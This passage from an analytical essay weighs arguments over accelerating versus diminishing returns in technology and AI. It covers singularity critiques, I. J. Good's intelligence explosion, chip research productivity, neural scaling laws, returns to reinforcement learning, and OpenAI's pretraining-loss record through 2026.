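Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the assumption in a 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that as scientists study a natural system in more depth, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each further step is harder, an effect they called the "complexity brake". In the research equation, this amounts to a large positive β for brain science.

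According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves used the complexity brake to argue against human-level AI by 2045. In their view, faster hardware is not enough without software, which developers could get by understanding the brain in detail, copying one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, which they thought the complexity brake made unlikely. According to Innovation Toronto, Allen compared the task to a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer a jet engine.

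In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He mainly countered that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. By his estimate, the genome's 800 million bytes compress to about 50 million, so the brain's trillions of connections must come largely from repeating a modest number of patterns. He later described Allen's view as "scientist's pessimism", the outlook of people absorbed in the difficulties of their next step.

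The genome argument is weaker than it looks, because short instructions can be extremely hard to understand. But AI developers have largely avoided this problem by training neural networks on huge amounts of data. The resulting systems write software and prove theorems, although nobody has a detailed theory of the brain. So Allen and Greaves were probably wrong to think AI had to wait for neuroscience. A similar brake could still slow AI research itself if each improvement in training methods takes more experiments than the one before.

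### Innovations per head

The physicist Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, looked for a slowdown across technology as a whole. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology, and divided the number in each year by the world's population. His fitted curve peaks in 1873 and declines throughout the twentieth century. A second measure, US patents per resident, peaked in 1916. Reason (2005) notes that it had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999.

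Huebner concluded that technology had reached 85% of an economic limit, beyond which further advances would not be worth their cost, and that it would reach 95% in 2038.

Kurzweil dismissed the list of events as arbitrary. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* objects to the patent series because patent law changed a great deal over the period. But it also reports that Michael Woodley (2012) compared Huebner's index with others compiled for different purposes, and found a correlation of 0.865 with the figures in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. The pattern therefore appears in more than one list. Historians could still share a bias, for instance if they need several decades to recognise which inventions mattered. In Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), the futurist John Smart offers another explanation, that machines now do more of the innovating,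 where people are less likely to notice it.

World population is also a poor measure of research effort, since much of its growth was in poor countries that did little research. Huebner acknowledges this and cites it as a reason for looking at US patents. He argues that dividing by education spending instead would probably make the decline steeper.

Even a steep decline in inventions per head would not show that technology is near a limit. Suppose 100 inventions a year each improve technology by 0.02%, for total growth of about 2% a year. If the population doubles and the number of inventions stays at 100, inventions per head halve, but technology still grows about 2% a year. Huebner considers only two curves for the innovation rate per head, exponential growth and a bell curve. The bell curve adds up to a finite total, so choosing it assumes a limit, and the 85% figure depends on that choice.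 His evidence does count against β being 0, since it suggests that a better technological base did not make the average person more inventive.

He also suggests that the limit may lie in the human brain, in which case artificial intelligence could raise the rate of innovation again.

### S-curves made of S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis accepts that new methods replace old ones, but denies that this can continue indefinitely. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argues that successive S-curves join into a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Growth along the larger curve looks exponential at first. Modis calculates that by the time it visibly departs from an exponential, it has reached about 13% of the ceiling, which leaves room for a further sevenfold increase.

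One of his examples is the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries and then tailed off. But there are only so many stable elements to discover, and nobody knows whether useful inventions are limited in the same way. Ceilings are also hard to predict. Modis expected internet use to stop at 72% of Americans and not much above 67% of people in the European Union, but well over 80% of people in both places now use it.

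His broader argument concerns the pace of major change in history. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses the same 14 milestones as his 2025 paper, from the domestication of fire to AI, and assumes that all are equally important. He defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so:

complexity added by a milestone = constant / years until the next milestone

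The bell curve he fits to the results again peaks around the present. He expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050, probably including bioengineering and quantum computing, and thinks it will add less complexity than AI.

The underlying dates do not show a peak yet. The gaps between the last six milestones are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, and the last is the shortest of all. Modis also cannot calculate how much complexity AI added until the next milestone arrives, so he takes AI's value from the curve he fitted to the first 13 milestones.

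Small changes in the dates chosen for milestones also affect the results. Modis dates the internet to 1995 and AI to 2023. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the gap would be 17 years instead of 28, and the complexity he assigns to the internet would be about 65% higher. He consulted lists by eminent scientists to reduce this subjectivity, and describes the method as approximate.

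Modis's earlier forecasts give some idea of the error. Using a longer list of 28 milestones starting with the Big Bang, he found that an exponential curve put the next one in 2009 and a bell curve put it in 2033. His later date for AI is 14 years after the first forecast and 10 years before the second, which hardly favours either. The earlier study also put the peak of change in the mid-1990s, a couple of decades before his later estimate.

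Modis also cautions that recent events seem more important than distant ones, so milestones may crowd together near the present in any age. This doubt applies to Kurzweil too, who used Modis's milestone data in *The Singularity Is Near* to argue that change was accelerating. If the crowding is an illusion, the data cannot show either an acceleration or a peak.

### From better tools to better designers

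In Kurzweil's equations, better computers speed up the growth of knowledge, whoever does the research. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good considered what would happen if machines replaced the researchers. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

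But the improvement from each machine to the next could shrink. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the premise that rules this out, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, intelligence grows without limit.

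Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even after infinitely many generations, the total gain would be only about 21%. Every machine would be better than its predecessor, as Good predicted, but there would be no explosion.

The proportionality thesis concerns gains per generation rather than per year. If each generation takes the same time, constant percentage gains produce steady exponential growth, which corresponds to an r of 1 when AI does all the research. Growth accelerates if smarter machines also finish each generation sooner, and slows if each generation needs longer experiments or larger factories.

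In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), an AI researcher, treated this as an economic question, asking what return an AI would get from reinvesting its thinking in better hardware, better algorithms or more copies of itself. He disputed that the history of human research can settle the question, because human brains stayed roughly the same while technology improved. That history covers similar minds using better tools, so it provides little evidence about better minds.

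Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution instead. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and he inferred that the benefits of a better brain did not fall off steeply over that range. The comparison is suggestive, but natural selection acts on reproductive success, which differs from the ability to design minds. If larger brains helped mainly in outwitting other people, selection could have kept favouring them even when the absolute gain was small, as in one of Tainter's arms races. Yudkowsky did not claim to have measured the return. He proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns so that others could check it against history.

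In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) rejects the claim that self-improving AI would sustain rapid growth for long. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, so AI researchers would face the same falling productivity as human ones. He adds that one slow step, such as building hardware, can hold up the whole process, and that physical limits apply. He also argues that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in ability. In chess, for example, a program needs many times more computing power for each equal gain in playing strength.

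The last point depends on how one measures ability, since equal steps in a chess rating need not have equal value. Falling research productivity challenges the proportionality thesis more directly, but it shows only that β is positive, and λ may be larger. Thorstad's leading example is the computer chip. Whether it counts against an intelligence explosion depends on how much faster chips improved than research effort grew.

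## Computer chips and the research effort behind each improvement

Chips have improved far faster than the research effort behind them has grown, so they support Thorstad's argument less than they seem to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the research effort behind Moore's law has risen 18-fold since the early 1970s.

### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

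In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort using the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. For conglomerates, they used patent records to estimate how much of the research concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of male graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

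The measure of output is Moore's law, a steady growth rate of 35% a year, or a doubling every two years. Research effort rose 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity, the growth rate divided by the effort, fell at the same pace. Dividing the 35% growth in output by the 6.8% growth in effort gives an r of about 5.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth of effort per year | Implied r |
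|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest count of the industry | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broadest count of the industry | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Intel is a poor guide to the industry because in 1971 it was a young company with only 0.4% of the industry's research spending. But even its figures give an r well above 1.

An r of 5.1 means that each doubling of research effort came with a 35-fold rise in the number of transistors on a chip. Over the whole period, effort rose 18-fold and the number of transistors rose about 3 million-fold. The marginal return on research, measured in transistors, was therefore rising. A β of about 0.2 means that ideas also became harder to find.

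Even a β this small makes a large difference over four decades. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, if the industry had kept its research force at its 1971 size, transistors per chip would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, and growth would have slowed from 35% to about 9% a year. Chip designers' computers improved throughout the period, so these estimates already include whatever help the computers gave them. The estimates are therefore evidence against Kurzweil's equations, which assume a β of 0.

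Other fields did much worse than chips.

| Field | Measure of progress | β | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 |
| US listed companies | Sales | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy | Output per unit of labour and capital | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat | Yield per acre | 3.7–6.8 | 0.15–0.27 |
| Corn | Yield per acre | 4.5–7.2 | 0.14–0.22 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though a given percentage improvement in chips reduced it by less. Bloom and colleagues attribute the faster fall to strong demand for better chips, which led companies to keep expanding their research.

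The comparison depends on the units, because doubling the number of transistors may not be worth as much as doubling the wheat harvest. If Bloom and colleagues had counted the transistors along one edge of a square instead of those inside it, the same history would give chips an r of about 2.6.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings, a chip has about 32 million times as many transistors as at the start, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as many as the first did and would be expected to take more work. Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" By their figures, the number of transistors added per researcher rose about 165,000-fold. But adding one transistor to a chip that already has billions brings very little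 benefit, so this count probably overstates the benefit as much as counting doublings understates it.

Other critics accept the figures but doubt that a shortage of ideas explains them. Gold, for example, blames the way people organise science. That explanation is less convincing for chips, where companies compete fiercely and engineers can point to physical reasons for the rising cost.

### Why each step costs more

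Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were better in almost every way. If engineers halved every dimension and the voltage, they could fit four times as many transistors in the same area. Each transistor switched twice as fast and used a quarter of the power, so the chip got no hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974.

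Dennard scaling, the practice of lowering voltage as transistors shrink, broke down around 2005 because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak too much current. With the voltage fixed, halving the transistors' dimensions and doubling their speed would make a chip of the same size produce four times as much heat. Manufacturers therefore slowed the increase in clock speeds. Desktop processors went from about 33 million cycles a second in 1990 to 3.8 billion in 2004, but the fastest now reach only about 6 billion.

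Printing smaller transistors also became harder. Chipmakers project the pattern of a circuit onto silicon with light, and for years they used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). To print much finer details, they had to expose the same layer several times with different patterns, and each extra exposure took time and could introduce errors. Extreme-ultraviolet light, at 13.5 nanometres, can print many of these layers with a single exposure each. But air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. A standard machine costs roughly $200 million, and the newest type nearly twice that.

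A leading-edge factory cost $1–2 billion in the mid-1990s and costs $20 billion or more today. Transistor density rose several thousand-fold over the same period, so the factory cost per transistor still fell steeply. But few companies can afford such a factory. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines. Three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. When AI companies bought up memory in 2025, memory prices also rose for makers of phones, cars and game consoles.

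This is complexity in Tainter's sense, with more specialised parts that all have to work together. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of r leaves out the cost of this complexity in factories, because they count only research budgets. It also attributes to chip research some advances that came from other fields, such as materials science. The true r is therefore probably below 5.

### Other ways to make computing cheaper

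When clock speeds stalled, designers put more processors side by side. Graphics processors (GPUs), first built to draw images, contain thousands of small arithmetic units. They suit neural networks, whose calculations are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers that are easy to split among those units. But if 5% of a job has to run in sequence, adding processors can't make the whole job more than 20 times as fast.

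Designers also made hardware more specialised. Google's TPU chips and the matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and need much less of the control circuitry that lets an ordinary processor run any program.

Lower precision also made chips faster. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so developers moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or even 4-bit ones. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes it about eight times as fast. Epoch AI sees little or no room to reduce precision further.

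Much of the remaining work concerns moving data. Arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, so manufacturers now package stacks of memory beside the processor. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large pieces of silicon so that they work as one chip. Fast network links let tens of thousands of chips train a single model.

Together these changes made up for much higher chip prices. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost six times as much as its P100 had in 2016 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar.

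### Price-performance and energy efficiency since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance buyers got per inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips rose about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36–66%). At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. It grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then began roughly doubling each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

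Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, a growth rate of 32% a year. The recent rate is higher, but it covers only one big generational change, so it is weak evidence of acceleration.

Epoch AI's 49% estimate leaves out most of the gain from lower precision, because it multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. The estimate also relies on peak specifications, which real programs seldom reach, and on prices that include Nvidia's large profit margin. If Nvidia cut its margin, performance per dollar would rise without any technical advance.

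Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, estimates that it doubles every two years. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020, a gain of about 32% a year. Because computation per watt and per dollar have risen at similar rates, a dollar spent on AI chips adds about as much to electricity demand as it did before. Total consumption has therefore risen with spending.

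### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling every seven months since 2022. In October 2026, it estimated that this total had grown roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months.

The computing power that companies buy equals their spending multiplied by performance per dollar. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, in constant 2025 dollars, make it possible to separate these two factors.

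| Period | Quarterly spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to early 2024 | 5.9-fold | 1.03-fold | 6.1-fold |
| Early 2024 to late 2025 | 2.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 6.6-fold |
| Whole period | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 40-fold |

Almost all of the surge in 2023 came from higher spending. After that, better chips and higher spending contributed about equally. Over the whole period, purchases doubled a little more than five times, and four of those doublings came from higher spending.

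If spending stopped growing, the amount of computing power purchased would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, which is 49% a year. It would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months. Spending can't keep growing at its recent rate for long. AI companies' capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If it grew about 75% a year, as spending on chips did from early 2024 to late 2025, it would reach roughly $17 trillion within five years, about half of the current output of the US economy.

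### What users get from faster chips

A faster chip doesn't always give its user a faster computer. In 1995 the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth popularised the observation, now known as Wirth's law, that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. When hardware is plentiful, programmers add features and spend less time making their code efficient. If a processor becomes ten times as fast and the new version of a program needs eight times as many operations, the user's work runs only 1.25 times as fast. Operations per dollar therefore overstate the benefit to the user. However, Wirth's law is an adage rather than a measurement, and users may value some of the extra features.

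AI developers use up hardware gains too, by running larger models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks to more costly models. But it finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, much faster than better chips alone could achieve. Users can therefore get last year's quality for far less, but may pay more if they always want the best model.

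Counting raw operations can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity accounts for memory and communication between chips, which a count of operations omits.

### How Tainter and Kurzweil can both cite chips

Tainter can cite the 18-fold rise in research effort per doubling, the $20 billion factories and the dependence on a few suppliers. If users value every doubling equally, the benefit from each additional researcher has fallen steeply, as he would expect. He can also point out that cheaper computing has not reduced the industry's demand for money or electricity.

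Kurzweil can cite the growth in computing power per dollar, which continued the long rise on his price chart. When clock speeds levelled off, designers found other methods, much as his account of successive S-curves predicts. The number of transistors also grew far faster than the research effort, with an r of about 5.

The record supports Kurzweil's forecast of continued rapid improvement better than his explanation for it. Even with better computers, the industry needed more researchers just to keep chips improving at a constant rate. Tainter was right that each proportional step would take more research effort, but in chips the added effort has not yet outweighed the gains.

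Chips also don't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible, as Thorstad suggests they do. Their r is well above the threshold of 1, though that threshold applies only if better chips raise research effort in proportion. In practice, companies first have to manufacture the chips in large numbers and install them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, just building a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years.

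Bloom and colleagues' data also stop in 2014, before most AI chips existed, and r may have fallen since. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, research effort on AI chips must grow faster than that for r to be below 1. Up-to-date figures for chip companies' research budgets would help determine whether it does.

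## What more training compute buys

AI developers use much of the computing power they buy for training. They can forecast part of the result, because a base model's loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises. The shape of that curve determines how much the next increase in compute will lower the loss.

### The scaling laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured the curve in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by training models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They found power laws, in which multiplying an input by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage. Some of these held over a range of more than ten million to one. For training compute, used as efficiently as possible, the law is:

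L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

| Training compute | Loss | Fall from the previous row | Fall per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.109 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.097 | 0.0011 |
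| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.086 | 0.0001 |

Training compute has steeply diminishing returns when measured by loss. At each step in the table, an extra unit of compute reduces loss by about an eleventh as much as at the step before, so a developer who only adds chips is on the flattening part of Tainter's curve.

A pure power law would eventually bring the loss down to zero, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. No model can know which name a novelist will choose for a character. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore included a floor in their formula, which they fitted to more than 400 training runs:

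L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The floor of 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of text.

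Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token of text, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against the amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used about as much compute as DeepMind had spent on Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their formula gives a lower loss for Chinchilla (1.94) than for Gopher (1.99), and Chinchilla did better on most benchmarks.

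Chinchilla's loss was 0.05 lower than Gopher's, which removed almost a fifth of the roughly 0.3 by which Gopher's loss exceeded the floor. When compute is split optimally between model size and training text, ten times more compute lowers the part of the loss above the floor by about 30%. The floor is uncertain. Epoch AI researchers refitted the published data in 2024 and estimated it at 1.82.

### Why loss is a poor measure of usefulness

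Loss is an average over all tokens, so small changes in it add up over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.91 gives the correct next token a probability of about 40% on (geometric) average, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47%. Over 100 tokens, the second model gives the whole correct text about 3 million times the probability that the first does. On a task that requires many correct steps in a row, a model can go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding while its loss changes little.

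The gain could also come from predicting things nobody needs, such as how a programmer words comments. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers make the related objection that a low loss does not prove a model's answers are accurate. The scaling laws forecast loss well, but not which abilities will appear at a given loss or what those abilities will be worth.

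### From larger models to longer reasoning

In late 2024, the press reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. But the same article gives another explanation for the shortage of large new models. Anthropic had reportedly trained one that performed as expected, then used it to generate training data for a smaller model that was cheaper to run. At the time, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its largest public model and $15 for its mid-sized one.

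OpenAI released its large model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to a lukewarm reception. GPT-5 followed that summer with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes. A shortage of chips was part of the reason. A training run with 100 times the compute of GPT-4 would have needed about 800,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for roughly three months. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025, many of which were being used to serve customers.

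Meanwhile, developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models, called reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more compute for each question.

Extra compute when a model is used has diminishing returns too. The simplest way to use it is to let the model try a problem repeatedly and keep any answer that passes a check. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and almost 100% after 1,000. The first 10 attempts add nearly one percentage point each, while the last 900 add an average of about 0.04. A model with a 10% chance per attempt needs only 10 attempts to reach 65%, so better training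 makes repeated attempts much more effective.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that returns to reinforcement learning fall even faster. In the charts he used, which OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, o1, a hundredfold increase in the compute used for reasoning raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimated that matching the effect of 100 times as much reasoning would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Early increases were cheap because reinforcement learning started as a small part of the training budget. Once a company spends as much on it as on pretraining, the next tenfold increase costs as much as ten pretraining runs.

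Ord also argued that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to reason for longer. If so, part of the improvement requires developers to pay for more compute with every answer, on top of the cost of training.

Ord's figures come from one early model, and a percentage score is a crude measure of progress because it has a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and the use of more compute when running models all expanded within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that recent gains depend mainly on ever-higher running costs. A reader commenting on it suggests testing this by checking whether the cost of using models doubles faster than the length of the tasks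 they can complete. The price of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling rapidly, which offsets some of the cost that worries Ord.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured this loss on a fixed set of code from its codebase that it had held out of training.

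GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Scores then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, apart from a dip for GPT-4.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the decline resumed with GPT-5.3. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving important open problems in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70, but does not know what they will be.

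The models' capabilities improved rapidly during the flat years. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply published that December, that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his comparison of losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

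| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but both reasoning models score higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

The flat stretch also doesn't show that returns to pretraining compute had fallen to zero, because OpenAI published losses without the compute used, and for part of this time it was training smaller, cheaper models. A chart of loss alone can't show gains in algorithmic efficiency. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads the later decline as confirmation that pretraining had not reached a limit, and the 2026 models support that.

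### The faster fall in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated how sharply the trend changed by fitting two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, leaving out an unreleased internal one (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the faster rate continued, a model with a loss of 0.76 would have a successor at 0.68–0.70 within about six months, compared with around three years at the old rate.

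According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's estimates of the multiple ranged from four to ten, depending on how it fitted the trend. The second line also covers less than a year.

Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, along with compute it had been unable to use for pretraining.

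A rough calculation supports this. Suppose OpenAI had raised its training compute 4.5-fold a year after GPT-4, in line with the industry trend. With the exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling law, its models' loss would have fallen about 7% a year and reached roughly 0.70 by autumn 2026. The exponent comes from a different kind of text, and the calculation ignores the floor and better algorithms. Still, a loss of 0.76 is no lower than steady scaling would have produced, so most of the recent speed of decline could be catching up to that trend. In that case, the decline should slow by about mid-2027. If it doesn't, stronger feedback from AI to AI research becomes a more likely explanation.

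How much extra compute the fall in loss represents depends on the unknown floor. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by 30% for each tenfold increase in compute, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 is then equivalent to about 17 times as much compute if the floor is 0.5, 60 times if it is 0.6, and 2,500 times if it is 0.7. Pachocki likewise expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. Progress could therefore continue even as the loss curve flattens.

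### Doubts about the measurement

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the newer tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.96 on the newer scale.

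GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, according to OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. Without the correction, its loss of 0.876 is what the 2020 scaling law would predict from only about twice GPT-4's compute. Even this small correction raises that estimate to about six times, much closer to Karpathy's figure. The tokenizer change could have made the flat years look flatter than they were, but it came too early to explain the fall in 2026.

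OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Every model is tested on the same code, so random quirks of the sample should partly cancel out in comparisons between models. A systematic bias is harder to rule out. If newer models trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, their scores would improve more than their general ability.

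As a partial check, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokenizer. Its loss was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model and well below GPT-4's. Because MAI-2 comes from a different company, this result makes it less likely that OpenAI's models improved simply by becoming familiar with OpenAI's code. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests measuring loss per byte of text when comparing companies that use different tokenizers.

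Techkoll reports that Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because the losses had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. METR found no matching break in two broad measures of capability. Its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long reasoning, and that using it well raises benchmark scores without changing the loss. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3.

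### Hard problems and extra computing power

Some critics argue that extra computing power will achieve little, however well developers use it. They draw on computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For example, a standard exact method for finding the shortest route through a list of cities takes roughly twice as much work with each added city, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more cities in the same time. If the problems that matter are like this, even a vast increase in computing power would let AI solve only slightly larger ones.

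The writer Gwern Branwen replied to this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Complexity results usually describe exact answers in the worst case, while people mostly need a good answer to a typical case. For example, researchers have found a route through 1.9 million towns and cities worldwide that is provably at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. Branwen adds that complexity limits apply to humans as well, so they do not prevent AI from being far better than people at the same task. A small advantage can also have large effects when it decides a competition or compounds over many decisions.

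Branwen's reply refutes the claim that complexity theory rules out powerful AI, but it shows only that large returns are possible. Researchers still have to measure the actual returns. For predicting text, they have found that the compute needed to reach a lower loss follows a power law, so it grows much more slowly than it would under an exponential relationship. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a similar percentage until the loss gets close to its floor.

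### How far text and electricity will stretch

In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on 300 trillion tokens once would take about 3 × 10^28 operations, over 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4. Developers can stretch the supply by repeating text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that up to four passes over the same text work nearly as well as fresh text.

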